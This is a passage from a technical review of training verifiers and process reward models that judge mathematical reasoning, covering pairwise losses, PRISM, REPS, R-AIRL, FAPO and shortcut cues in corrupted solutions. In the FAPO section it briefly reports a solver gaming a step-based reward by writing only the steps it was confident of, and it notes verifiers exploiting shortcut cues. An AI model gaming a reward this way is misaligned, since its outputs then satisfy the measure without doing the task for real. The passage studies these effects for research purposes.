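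Close matching can leave gaps in what the verifier learns. If every planted error is a miscalculation, both solutions in each pair interpret the question correctly, and the verifier gets no training in spotting a misreading. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses this problem for edited text. In its analysis, a valid feature that the editors never change looks just like an irrelevant one. If they change only a small part of what matters, a model trained on the edited examples can do worse than one trained without them. The pairs therefore need to cover different kinds of error while each stays closely matched.

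### Comparing the losses on the same data

Two experiments hold the data fixed and change the loss. Both use ordinary sampled solutions with outcome labels, so they test the pairwise loss without closely matched pairs. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, trained a verifier of about two million parameters that reads a language model's internal states instead of its text. In Best-of-8 on GSM8K, accuracy was 85.9% with the pairwise loss and 83.9% with cross-entropy. On MATH-500, a sample of the MATH problems, it was 66.9% with the pairwise loss and 66.6% with cross-entropy, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

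Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) compared the losses in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, using a one-billion-parameter verifier that ranks Python programs. The verifier trained with the pairwise loss chose better programs on both benchmarks. They suggest that relative quality is easier to learn than absolute correctness. Pairwise training does seem to help verifiers choose among answers to the same question, but these verifiers are small, and the gain in mathematics is at most two points.

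A drawback of training on pairs is that scores for different questions may not be comparable. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski studied this with ratings of helpfulness, not reasoning. They trained otherwise identical models with and without a term that ties the average score for each prompt to the average human rating. Without the term, the larger model ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%). But when they used the scores to pick the best 30% of responses across all prompts, the set it chose was rated 0.118 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 4, than the set chosen by the model trained with the term. Developers who filter a dataset or reject every solution below a fixed score could face the same problem.

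Another approach is to show the verifier both solutions at once. The pairwise loss compares scores only during training, and the verifier still reads each solution alone. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models read two solutions side by side and rate both from 1 to 10, in a tournament that matched solutions with similar records. This raised accuracy by up to 10% over rating each solution alone. However, it requires extra comparisons for every question and can't score a solution when there is no other to compare it with.

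### PRISM: a pairwise loss for single steps

The fullest test of pairwise training on reasoning steps is PRISM, a training recipe that Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) present in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*. They start by observing that process reward models often accept incorrect steps. On PRMBench, a test of step-level judgement that uses planted errors, the widely used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepts 95.4% of correct steps but also 69.3% of incorrect ones (its false-positive rate). GenPRM-7B is stricter in the same comparison, rejecting 73.9% of incorrect steps but also nearly half of the correct ones.

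Agrawal and colleagues attribute this leniency partly to imbalanced training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions end correctly. The imbalance arose because OpenAI mostly showed annotators wrong-answer solutions that its reward model at the time had scored highly, according to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which introduced the dataset. Since the labels stop at the first error, a typical solution supplies several correct steps and one incorrect one. A verifier trained on such data with cross-entropy can do fairly well by approving most steps.

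Rebalancing the data helped little when *Athena* (2025) tried it on a verifier for mathematics with images. Showing the verifier flawed solutions twice as often raised Best-of-8 accuracy from 74.8% to 75.2%, and showing them ten times as often gave 74.9%.

PRISM changes the loss instead. Each training example consists of a question, the steps so far, and two candidates for the next step, one correct and one incorrect. The "step-contrastive" loss is the pairwise loss applied to the two candidates. This pairing removes the imbalance between correct and incorrect steps, and both candidates follow the same question and earlier steps.

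Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the benefit of training on pairs with a verifier that scores a correct step 0.85 and a nearly identical step with an arithmetic slip 0.80. Cross-entropy pushes the 0.80 strongly towards zero, which may also lower the scores of the sound reasoning that both steps contain. The step-contrastive loss only widens the gap between the two scores.

Contrary to the paper's claim, PRISM's loss depends somewhat on the overall level of the scores, because the scores are probabilities. Suppose a verifier that gives most steps high scores gives a correct step 0.95 and an incorrect one 0.90, which are σ(2.94) and σ(2.20). Subtracting 2.57 from both 2.94 and 2.20 changes the probabilities to 0.59 and 0.41. The gap grows from 0.05 to 0.18 and the loss falls, though the verifier is no better at telling which step is right. Some of PRISM's effect could therefore come from lowering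 such a verifier's scores on every step.

### Is an early but true step an error?

PRM800K yielded about 26,000 pairs of this kind. Agrawal and colleagues raised the total to about 220,000, without new human labels, by using later steps from the same solution as incorrect candidates. They reasoned that random steps from other problems are too easy to reject and that artificial edits leave traces. A later step is on topic, in the same style, and may well be true, but it comes too soon. In their example, a solution to a quadratic equation states the root before doing the algebra.

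Whether stating the root early is a mistake depends on the standard. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context. In a sound solution, each conclusion follows from the question and the steps before it, so it also follows from the question alone. In strict logic, then, the early root is not an error. The instructions for PRM800K were more demanding and required each step to be appropriate in context and contain only computations that a reader can easily verify. They allowed a solution to skip a line of simple algebra, but not to state the root of a difficult equation without deriving it.

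Penalizing big jumps makes sense because a verifier that approves any true statement would let through the Miracle Steps that Mang and colleagues found. But a capable model may compress three easy steps into one, and a verifier trained on PRISM's pairs could penalize that brevity. The verifier might also learn to reject premature steps without checking the mathematics, since these steps often mention quantities that the solution hasn't introduced yet.

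The pairwise loss makes the labels easier to defend. It requires only that the actual next step score higher than the premature one, which is usually reasonable even if both are acceptable, whereas cross-entropy would require labeling the premature step as wrong.

### Discarding the pairs the verifier gets wrong

Agrawal and colleagues trained on only some of the 220,000 pairs. They measured each pair's difficulty by subtracting the verifier's score for the incorrect candidate step from its score for the correct one. They discarded every pair with a negative gap, where the verifier scored the incorrect step higher, because they considered such pairs too hard to learn from reliably. They then trained in four rounds, moving from wide gaps to narrow ones, an approach known as curriculum learning. The narrowest gaps in the main runs were 0.1 to 0.2.

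The filter left 132,000 pairs, including 12,000 of the 26,000 that involved no later steps. More than half of the 132,000 were in the easiest group, with gaps of 0.5 or more. The filter presumably removes many bad labels, including some on early steps that are acceptable. It also removes the clearest examples of the problem PRISM is meant to fix, a verifier preferring a wrong step to a right one.

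### Results on step-level tests

The PRMBench results partly separate the effects of the loss, the extra pairs and the curriculum. All the models start from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

| Further training | Incorrect steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Pairwise loss and curriculum, 12,000 pairs | 60.6% | 7.2% |
| Cross-entropy, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% |
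| Full PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The extra pairs helped little with cross-entropy and much more with the pairwise loss, while the curriculum made little difference on the smaller set. The pairwise loss also did better in a separate comparison on identical data, where verifiers trained with it accepted 61.8% of incorrect steps, compared with 67.3% for cross-entropy.

The full recipe nearly triples the share of correct steps that the verifier rejects. Greater strictness would explain this, and so would a learned tendency to reject true steps that come early. Strictness cannot be the whole explanation, because when Agrawal and colleagues varied the score needed for acceptance, PRISM offered a better trade-off between rejecting correct steps and accepting incorrect ones than the original model did. The overall PRMBench score also rose from 65.5 to 68.0.

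The improvement is also uneven across types of error. The PRMBench score for detecting circular reasoning rose from 55.0 to 66.0, but the score for detecting steps that contradict earlier ones rose only from 67.4 to 67.5. Training on the 12,000 pairs without later steps had already raised the circular reasoning score to 63.2, so later steps explain little of that gain.

The results on ProcessBench, where the errors are natural, are less favourable. The table compares the original model with PRISM after the last reported round.

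| Problems | First error found in flawed solutions | Sound solutions recognized | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.0% → 73.4% | 96.4% → 93.8% | 81.8 → 82.4 |
| MATH | 67.0% → 72.6% | 91.1% → 82.0% | 77.2 → 77.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 54.6% → 58.5% | 85.5% → 72.6% | 66.7 → 64.8 |

PRISM finds more errors but also wrongly flags more sound solutions, and the two effects roughly cancel out. On OlympiadBench the loss is larger than the gain, and F1 on Omni-MATH also falls by one to two points. The paper's abstract reports higher F1 than strong verifiers across both benchmarks, but these figures do not show an overall improvement on ProcessBench.

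### A ceiling on Best-of-N

Agrawal and colleagues accept more false negatives because they think false positives do more harm. Their argument uses a simple model of Best-of-N in which the verifier either accepts or rejects each solution and the system picks at random among those it accepts. Let p now be the share of sampled solutions that are correct and α the share of incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts every correct solution, the chance of picking a correct one approaches

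p/(p + (1 − p)α)

as N grows. More samples bring more correct solutions, but they bring accepted incorrect ones in the same proportion, so accuracy levels off below 100% whenever α is above zero. If the verifier never accepts an incorrect solution, on the other hand, rejecting some correct ones only means that the system has to draw more samples.

If p = 0.3 and α is taken from the PRMBench rates, the ceiling is 0.38 for the original model (α = 0.693) and 0.48 for PRISM (α = 0.471). This is only an illustration, because the PRMBench rates are for steps, not whole solutions.

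The claim that false negatives only slow things down holds when α is zero, which is not the case for any of these verifiers. If the verifier rejects a share β of correct solutions, the ceiling becomes

p(1 − β)/(p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α).

With the measured values of β, 0.043 and 0.127, the ceilings are 0.37 for the original model and 0.44 for PRISM, so PRISM's lead shrinks from about nine points to seven. The long-run result depends on the ratio (1 − β)/α, the rate at which the verifier accepts correct solutions divided by the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. This ratio is 1.38 for the original model and 1.85 for PRISM.

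False negatives also accumulate over long solutions. If a system accepts a solution only when every step passes, and the verifier's mistakes are independent, a sound ten-step solution passes 65% of the time with the original model and 26% of the time with PRISM. The system would need many more samples to benefit from the higher ceiling.

A second theorem in the paper states that pairwise training reduces false positives at any given rate of accepting correct steps. This theorem is less informative because it assumes that pairwise training raises the score of every correct step and lowers the score of every incorrect step by the same amount, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

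### Search with the trained verifier

PRISM was better than the original model at guiding search. Agrawal and colleagues tested it on 100 MATH-500 problems, the 2024 AIME and a set of programming tasks. They report accuracy gains of up to 22% in guided decoding, where the verifier scores partial solutions and the system extends the most promising ones, and up to 33% in Best-of-N. The Best-of-N gains were especially large when the solutions came from a Llama model rather than the verifier's own Qwen family.

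Those are the largest gains in any setting, and the mathematics tests are small. The selection rule also differs from the one in the theorem. The system adds up the verifier's scores for all solutions that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total, so a correct answer can win because many solutions with middling scores reach it, even if none of them scores highest. These tests check only final answers, so flawed positives still count as successes.

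## Do verifiers trained this way judge reasoning better?

Chi and Wang report gains in Best-of-8, and Agrawal and colleagues report gains in search, but both improvements are in final-answer accuracy, which a verifier could achieve just by recognizing right answers. A more direct test gives the verifier several solutions that reach the same right answer, only some of them through sound reasoning.

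### Choosing better positive examples

*Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2024) reports such a test on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that each require several facts. One question asks whether US Supreme Court justices have longer terms than most senators. Llama-2 7B generated one solution that reached the correct answer, yes, on the grounds that justices serve nine months, "which is longer than the 6-year term of a senator".

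Such solutions were common. Llama-2 reached the right answer in 59% of its solutions, but GPT-4 judged the reasoning valid in only 19% of those. So about 11% of all solutions reached the right answer with sound reasoning, 48% reached it with flawed reasoning, and 41% were wrong. If all the wrong solutions had flawed reasoning, then flawed reasoning led to the right answer 54% of the time, little better than a coin toss. GPT-4 may have been too strict, because its prompt told it to reject a solution when in doubt.

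Kawabata and Sugawara then trained three verifiers, also based on Llama-2 7B, with training sets of the same size. All three used solutions with wrong answers as negative examples and differed only in their positive examples. The lowest grade of positive examples consisted of wrong solutions with the right answer pasted in. The middle grade was the usual one, any solution with the right answer. The highest grade included only right-answer solutions whose reasoning GPT-4 had accepted.

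Each test question came with five solutions: one sound, two flawed with the right answer, and two flawed with the wrong answer. A verifier choosing at random would pick the sound solution 20% of the time. One that always recognized the right answer but ignored the reasoning would pick it a third of the time.

The verifier trained on the lowest grade scored barely above 20%. Its positive and negative examples contained the same kind of bad reasoning, so it could learn only from the answer or from a mismatch between the answer and the reasoning before it. The verifier trained on the highest grade was clearly better than the one trained on the usual data. As Kawabata and Sugawara replaced the usual examples with GPT-4's selection a tenth at a time, the verifier chose the sound solution increasingly often. It chose right answers at about the same rate throughout, so measuring only answers would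 not have shown the improvement.

REPS avoids relying on GPT-4 for training data by selecting positive examples through a tournament. Llama-2 compares eight solutions that reach the right answer, two at a time with five votes per match, and the overall winner becomes a positive example. The verifier is still trained on one solution at a time with cross-entropy, and the comparisons only determine what goes into its training set.

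| Benchmark | Sound solution chosen, usual training | Sound solution chosen, REPS | Right answer in Best-of-5, usual training | Right answer in Best-of-5, REPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 38.90% | 53.05% | 52.40% | 54.75% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 36.02% | 40.90% | 45.80% | 46.90% |
| StrategyQA | 30.13% | 38.96% | 67.10% | 67.25% |

The gain on ARC-Challenge is substantial. On StrategyQA, the REPS verifier scores only a few points above the one-third it could score by recognizing answers alone. Kawabata and Sugawara attribute the smaller gain on DROP to its arithmetic, where flawed reasoning seldom reaches the right answer, so the usual labels are more reliable.

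GPT-4 labelled the test solutions as sound or unsound, but it was not used to choose the REPS training examples, so the gains do not come from training on GPT-4's judgements. Its test labels were imperfect. For each benchmark, Kawabata and Sugawara read 100 solutions that GPT-4 had rejected and found no error in 3 to 10 of them.

When the researchers enlarged the tournament to as many as 64 solutions and raised the number of votes per match to as many as 20, the resulting verifiers chose the sound solution less often, and the winning solutions grew longer. The researchers suspect that Llama-2's preference for long texts builds up over the rounds. Repeated voting can also strengthen a small bias. If a model prefers the longer of two equally good solutions 60% of the time and its votes are independent, a majority of five votes favours the longer one 68% of the time, and a majority of 19 does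 so 81% of the time.

Despite this bias, choosing training solutions by comparing them worked better than scoring each one separately. Verifiers trained on the solutions that Llama-2 scored highest found the sound solution 45.0% of the time on ARC-Challenge and 30.4% on StrategyQA. The StrategyQA result is no better than that of the usual training. On DROP, the two selection methods did equally well.

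These experiments show that cleaner positive examples help a verifier tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. They do not test answer-matched pairs, because every solution marked as flawed had a wrong answer.

### Keeping the author's style from revealing the label

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar add corrupted solutions to the negative examples in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, R-AIRL, starts from worked solutions by an expert (either a person or a strong model). It then alternates between training a verifier to separate good solutions from bad ones and training a solver to write solutions that the verifier scores highly.

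R-AIRL puts writing by both the expert and the solver under each label, good and bad. If it simply labeled the expert's solutions good and the solver's bad, a verifier could learn to recognize the expert's style.

| Author | Labelled good | Labelled bad |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Original solutions | Corrupted copies |
| Solver | Solutions whose answer agrees with the expert's | Solutions whose answer disagrees |

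Fanconi and colleagues label the solver's solutions by "answer agreement", which is Cobbe and colleagues' labelling rule with the expert's answer as the reference. Despite its name, the rule does not produce answer-matched pairs, and it labels solutions good even when they reach the expert's answer through flawed reasoning. The corrupted copies do little to correct this on the medical and general-knowledge questions, because a language model writes them as plausible arguments for each wrong option.

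On GSM8K, a program corrupts the solutions by changing numbers slightly, flipping arithmetic signs, or swapping the final answer with an earlier number. Fanconi and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time while training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. They measured ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen solution with a right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen one with a wrong answer. Random guessing gives 50%. Calibration error is the typical gap between the probability a verifier assigns to solutions and the share of those solutions that are right.

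| Training data | AUROC | Calibration error | Gain from choosing among samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer agreement | 62% | 8% | 4 points |
| Answer agreement | 77% | 22% | 8 points |
| + changed numbers | 78% | 34% | 10 points |
| + swapped numbers | 84% | 27% | 15 points |
| + changed symbols | 85% | 31% | 18 points |

Answer agreement accounts for most of the improvement in AUROC. Of the corruptions, "number swapping" produced the largest gain, and it appears to be the one that changes the final answer. In the pen problem, it would leave both calculations intact and replace the final 76 with 96. A verifier could reject that solution by comparing its last two lines or by knowing the answer. Since AUROC here is also based on whether answers are right or wrong, the gain may have little to do with checking intermediate steps.

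The mixture made style less important to the verifier's scores. With all the corruptions, the correlation between the scores and the solutions' format fell from 0.28 to 0.11, while the correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 without answer agreement to 0.54.

Calibration got worse as ranking improved. The low calibration error in the first row is weak evidence of good judgment, because a verifier that gave every solution the same probability would be perfectly calibrated if that probability matched the share of right answers. Still, an error of 22% to 34% is a problem for anyone who wants to accept solutions above a fixed probability. The comparison between rows is also not perfectly controlled, because each setting trained its own solver, and solver accuracy ranged from 31% to 58%.

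A separate test looks at reasoning more directly. Fanconi and colleagues took GSM8K solutions with right answers, changed one number or operator, and left the final answer alone. They then looked for the sharpest drop in the verifier's score from one token, a word or part of a word, to the next. For verifiers trained to score every token, the drop fell within one token of the planted error in 48% to 66% of solutions, compared with 11% to 12% by chance. (The paper's highest figure, 86.1%, uses a looser criterion that chance alone would meet about 56% of the time.)

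Because the answer did not change, the verifiers must have responded to something in the text around the error. But they had trained on the same kinds of edit, and an edited step usually clashes with the next one. The test also doesn't show that they would score the whole flawed solution below the sound one.

### How useful the R-AIRL verifiers are

R-AIRL verifiers improved the choice among 16 sampled solutions in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points on GSM8K, came in a run where training had gone badly. In that run, the verifier raised the solver's accuracy from 38.4% to 55.7%. A model trained to imitate the expert's solutions reached 70.1% without a verifier.

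With 16 samples per question from that imitation-trained model on GSM8K, majority voting raised accuracy by 15.6 points, compared with 11.3 for the best R-AIRL verifier. Weighting the votes by the verifier's scores raised it by 16.4 points, only 0.8 more than plain voting. The verifiers were more useful with only two samples, when voting can do almost nothing and they added up to 6.4 points.

The verifiers also helped outside the subject they trained on. Fanconi and colleagues used verifiers based on Llama and Qwen3 models to choose among solutions from a Qwen2.5 model, testing them on all nine combinations of training and test subject, and all 18 results were positive. Verifiers trained on GSM8K added 4.9 and 9.3 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, and 3.0 and 5.5 points on medical questions.

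Some caution about the other transfer results seems sensible. In all four cases, the reported gains for medically trained verifiers on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro match those of verifiers trained on those subjects to a tenth of a point, which suggests a copying error. All the transfer results also measure final answers, so they do not show that an ability to check reasoning carried over.

As a training signal, R-AIRL beat imitation of the expert in seven of nine settings, but an answer check beat R-AIRL in all nine. The method therefore makes most sense where expert solutions exist but a program cannot check answers. These results are weak evidence that corrupted solutions teach a verifier more than answer labels do.

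### Training only on solutions with the right answer

Ding, Zhang and colleagues remove the answer as a cue altogether in *FAPO*. They wanted a small model that could detect flawed positives quickly enough to use during reinforcement learning. To train it, they collected solutions from Llama and Qwen models to competition problems and kept only those with the right final answer. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then looked for the first error in each solution three times, and they kept only the solutions for which all three results agreed. The final dataset has about 85,000 examples.

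They trained the detector, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, by reinforcement learning. The detector writes out its analysis before giving a verdict. It earns 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. If it correctly identifies a flawed positive, it also loses

|t̂ − t*| / n,

where t̂ is the step it names, t* is the labelled first error, and n is the number of steps. Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 4. Naming step 4 earns 1, and naming step 7 earns 0.7. The penalty discourages guessing "flawed" without finding the fault.

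Ding and colleagues tested the detector on human-labeled ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer. Precision is the share of flagged solutions that are flawed, and recall is the share of flawed solutions that the detector flags. F1 combines the two.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 on all of ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen model before training | 69.4% | 97.9% | 81.2 | 77.1 |
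| Same model after training | 87.5% | 91.4% | 89.4 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, which supplied the labels | 85.1% | 90.8% | 87.8 | 82.0 |

Before training, the model flagged nearly every flawed solution, but three in ten of its flags were false alarms. Ding and colleagues found that similar models often flagged trivial things such as unsimplified fractions. Training cut the false alarms to one in eight flags, but the model then missed a few more real errors. PRISM's training had the opposite effect, catching more errors but also rejecting more correct steps.

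This is the best evidence here that a verifier can learn to judge reasoning from examples in which the answer doesn't indicate whether the reasoning is correct. The errors in both the training and test data occurred naturally, and the small model performed slightly better than the model that labelled its data.

But the training solutions are not matched pairs. Each has its own label, and a question may not have both a sound and a flawed solution. Flawed positives are more common on harder problems, so a detector could improve somewhat just by flagging more solutions to hard questions. A matched pair rules this out because both solutions answer the same question. Ding and colleagues also did not train a comparison detector on the same number of labelled solutions with mixed answers, so some or all of the improvement might come from Qwen3-32B's labels, whatever the answers were.

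### Using the detector to train a solver

Ding and colleagues found that about 30% of the solver's right answers had flawed reasoning during ordinary answer-based training on competition problems. This share barely changed as accuracy rose. They first tried treating these answers as wrong. The solver ended up better but improved more slowly at the start, when it could seldom produce a fully sound solution.

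FAPO instead gives a sound solution 1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong answer −1. As in the training that Wen and colleagues analysed, the solver's update depends on how each reward compares with the group's average, which here is the share of sound solutions minus the share of wrong ones. Training therefore makes flawed positives more likely while wrong solutions outnumber sound ones, and less likely once the reverse is true. If one of eight solutions is sound, three are flawed positives and four are wrong, the average is −0.375, so the flawed positives become more likely. If later five are sound, two are flawed positives and one is wrong, the average is 0.5 and they become less likely.

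The table compares 32-billion-parameter solvers trained with answer rewards alone and with FAPO. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Test | Right answers | Flawed share of right answers, judged by Qwen3-32B | Flawed solutions found by hand, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% → 42.4% | 15.5% → 7.1% | 4 → 2 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% → 33.5% | 10.9% → 1.7% | 1 → 0 |
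| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% → 53.1% | 45.7% → 42.0% | 10 → 7 |

Accuracy also rose on programming tasks, from 28.6% to 33.6%, although the detector was trained only on mathematics. The reduction in flawed reasoning is less certain than the gain in accuracy because Qwen3-32B both labelled the detector's training data and judged the final solutions. The solver may partly have learned to avoid what Qwen3-32B marks as flawed. The hand checks also showed a reduction, but they covered only 20 solutions per test.

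On the multiple-choice questions, more than a third of the right answers still came from flawed reasoning by either count. With four options, bad reasoning has a good chance of ending on the right one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* correspondingly attributes the rarity of flawed positives on MATH to the many possible answers there. Keeping the answer fixed in training therefore matters most for subjects with few possible answers, yet FAPO trained its detector on competition mathematics.

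Penalizing flawed positives more heavily worked better still for a smaller solver. Its score rose from 32.1 without the penalty to 36.8 with the standard one, and to 39.6 when the penalty took effect at half the usual ratio of sound to wrong solutions. Results also depend on what the reward measures. When Ding and colleagues rewarded the proportion of correct steps before the first error, the solver learned to write only the steps it was confident of and skip the rest, after which progress stalled.

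Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, also found that checking the reasoning during training improves a solver. They rewarded a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model only when both the answer and the derivation passed, and its accuracy on three competition tests was 7 to 9 points higher than when the verifier checked only the answer. Across the verifiers they tried, a verifier's accuracy on their 2,530 expert-labelled solutions closely predicted how much the solver trained with it improved (R² above 0.92). Verifiers that judge derivations well may also be better at judging answers, so this correlation does not show how much of the improvement came from checking the reasoning.

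### Does it matter whether the answers match?

No published experiment seems to have trained one verifier on answer-matched pairs and another on the same number of pairs with different answers, though several studies have done something similar.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes a Thinking Reward Model trained on 103,000 pairs of solutions. The solutions came from several open models, and only those with right answers were kept. DeepSeek-V3.2 then chose the better of two solutions to the same question. Because both answers are right, the reward model can't use them to tell which solution was chosen. But the rejected solution may also be sound, so the reward model learns DeepSeek-V3.2's criteria for good reasoning and not necessarily the difference between valid and invalid steps.

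*StructReward* (2026) describes much closer pairs. A language model rewrites exactly one step of a solution that reaches the right answer, and a program confirms that the other steps are unchanged. Finding the altered step and picking the original version are then used as tasks in training a solver for problems with images, so they do not test a separate verifier. The program also checks only the structure of the solution, so it would not catch a rewritten step that is still correct.

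Research on training solvers gives mixed hints. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports that solvers learn from the quality of the reasoning in preference pairs, especially how well the steps fit together, and not from whether the answers are right. But Di and colleagues argue that flawed examples need wrong answers. When they stopped requiring wrong answers, their generator could write correct solutions, which then served as the rejected examples. That is a good reason to keep the requirement in their method, but it is weak evidence about flawed positives, because a generator rewarded for convincing reasoning and no longer for wrong answers may write sound solutions.

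There is some reason to expect that matching the answers would help. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave language models corrupted reasoning chains and recorded how their answers changed. For a three-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, removing only the line that stated the final answer reduced the effect of corruption near the end of the chain almost 20-fold. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer. It was answering questions rather than verifying solutions, but a verifier built on a similar model may also start out relying on the stated answer, and training on pairs with different answers could strengthen that reliance.

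The two verifiers are hard to compare fairly because keeping the final answer by editing only one step makes the flawed solution contradict itself, whereas propagating the error does not. Any difference between the verifiers could then come from the contradiction rather than the answer. A developer could avoid this by changing the question. In the pen problem, the same propagated error changes the answer if the question asks how many pens are left, but not if it asks whether more than 50 are left. The developer could train one verifier on pairs whose answers differ and another on pairs whose answers match, with the same calculations and errors in both. Testing both on natural flawed positives would then show how much matching the answers contributes, at least for problems that can take either form.

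## What shortcuts can a verifier find in corrupted solutions?

Shortcuts in matched pairs come from whatever else changes when a developer plants an error in a solution. The table lists the main ones, with examples from the pen problem (12 × 8 = 96, then 96 − 20 = 76).

| Cue | Example | What a verifier can do instead of checking the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Changed final answer | The planted 98 carries through to an answer of 78 | Work out or recall the answer and compare |
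| Clash with the next line | 12 × 8 = 98, then 96 − 20 = 76 | Check only that numbers carry over |
| Editing model's style | The rewritten step begins "Thus, it follows that" and no other step does | Recognize the phrasing |
| Length | The flawed solution is always two words longer | Prefer the shorter solution |
| Usual position of the error | The planted error is always in the last equation | Distrust late steps |
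| Narrow set of error types | Every false number is one too high or too low | Look for near misses and accept everything else |

One dataset can contain several of these cues. As the earlier calculation showed, two weak cues that point to the same label can outweigh a verifier's assessment of the reasoning.

### Style, length, position and error type

A reward model's score can depend on who wrote the text. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports that they give slightly but measurably higher scores to text from the language model they were built on. Suppose a developer has a Llama model corrupt human-written solutions and then trains a Llama-based verifier on the pairs. The verifier may start with a mild preference for the corrupted solutions, and training will teach it to penalize Llama's style as well as the errors. It could then underrate correct solutions that Llama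 wrote.

Length affects scores even when the content stays the same. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lengthened solution steps by duplicating text or having a language model reword them at greater length, without changing their meaning or correctness. Process reward models scored the longer versions higher. But other models have the opposite bias. In *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated steps as correct less often than it should have, by 7 to 10 percentage points for steps of up to 200 characters and by about 30 points for longer ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports both biases on mathematics questions, with an older reward model favouring wordy answers and some newer ones penalizing them. A developer therefore can't assume that a verifier starts out neutral about length, or know in advance whether it favours longer or shorter text.

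Part of the length effect in *LUCID* comes from position, because long steps tend to appear late in a solution. GPT-5-mini underrated later steps too, and the largest shortfall, 43.9 points, was for steps in the final fifth that restated earlier results.

Training data can teach the same habit. Suppose half of the chains are corrupted, every chain has ten steps, and the first error is equally likely to fall at any of them. If every step from the error onwards counts as wrong, as in Chi and Wang's data, then the first step is wrong in 5% of chains and the tenth in 50%. A verifier that labels steps separately can therefore beat chance by using only their positions. Comparing two versions of the same step removes this cue, because both have the same position. In other datasets, errors are concentrated at different positions. Misra and colleagues' program altered the first or last equation, while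 the errors in *MPBench* (2025), a test of step-checking on problems with images, cluster in the middle steps.

A narrow set of error types is harder to notice, because a verifier trained on it may still detect real errors of those types. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) corrupts GSM8K solutions with simple edits, shifting whole numbers by one, doubling them or halving them until half of the statements are wrong. In logic and common-sense chains, it negates each statement with probability one half. A verifier trained on the negated statements could learn to treat "not" as a sign of error.

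A detector that finds real signs of error may still miss signs that were not in its training data. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) presents a detector that looks for signs of error in a model's internal computation. When trained only on arithmetic exercises, the detector scored an AUROC of 57% on GSM8K, lower than a simpler baseline.

### An older version of the problem

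Researchers met the same problem in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) shows that a simple word-based classifier could do well on the task without seeing the premise. Workers often added a purpose to write a neutral sentence and negated something to write a contradiction. For example, to contradict a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, a worker wrote that she is "not taking money for any of her sticks".

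*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) tries to remove these cues with edited pairs. Human editors revised either the premise or the hypothesis so that the label changed. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 69% on SNLI before retraining on a mixture of original and revised examples, and 44% afterward, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

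The edited examples also helped models that saw both sentences:

| Training data | Accuracy on original examples | Accuracy on examples with revised premises |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original examples | 77.8% | 44.6% |
| 8,300 original and revised examples | 73.5% | 64.6% |
| 500,000 original examples | 90.4% | 54.3% |

Training on a small mixed set was more useful for the revised premises than training on 500,000 ordinary examples. The comparison somewhat favours the mixed set, because the same editing process produced both the training and test revisions.

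Revising the premise works especially well against hypothesis-only cues because the same hypothesis then appears with two labels. A developer could do the same for a verifier by editing the question and leaving the solution alone. If the shop now gives away 22 pens, the solution that ends in 76 becomes flawed, and no trace of editing in the solution can reveal the label. But such pairs teach the verifier to detect only one kind of error, a mismatch with the question, and the question could now contain traces of editing.

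Close matching also has a drawback. Joshi and He's analysis of counterfactually augmented data showed that a model learns little about valid features that the editors never change. For sentiment classification, *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used looser rewrites with more varied language. These improved accuracy on both familiar and new kinds of text, in some settings by more than hand-made edits did. The best pairs for a verifier may therefore differ by more than a single number, though looser edits are also more likely to leave traces of the editing.

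Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't remove the artifacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can also label model-written examples from the hypothesis alone. Classifiers trained on one model's examples did much better on other models' examples than on SNLI, so the models may leave similar traces. If a verifier trained on one model's corrupted solutions also does well on another's, it may still be relying on a trace that both models leave.

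### Ranking solutions without the question

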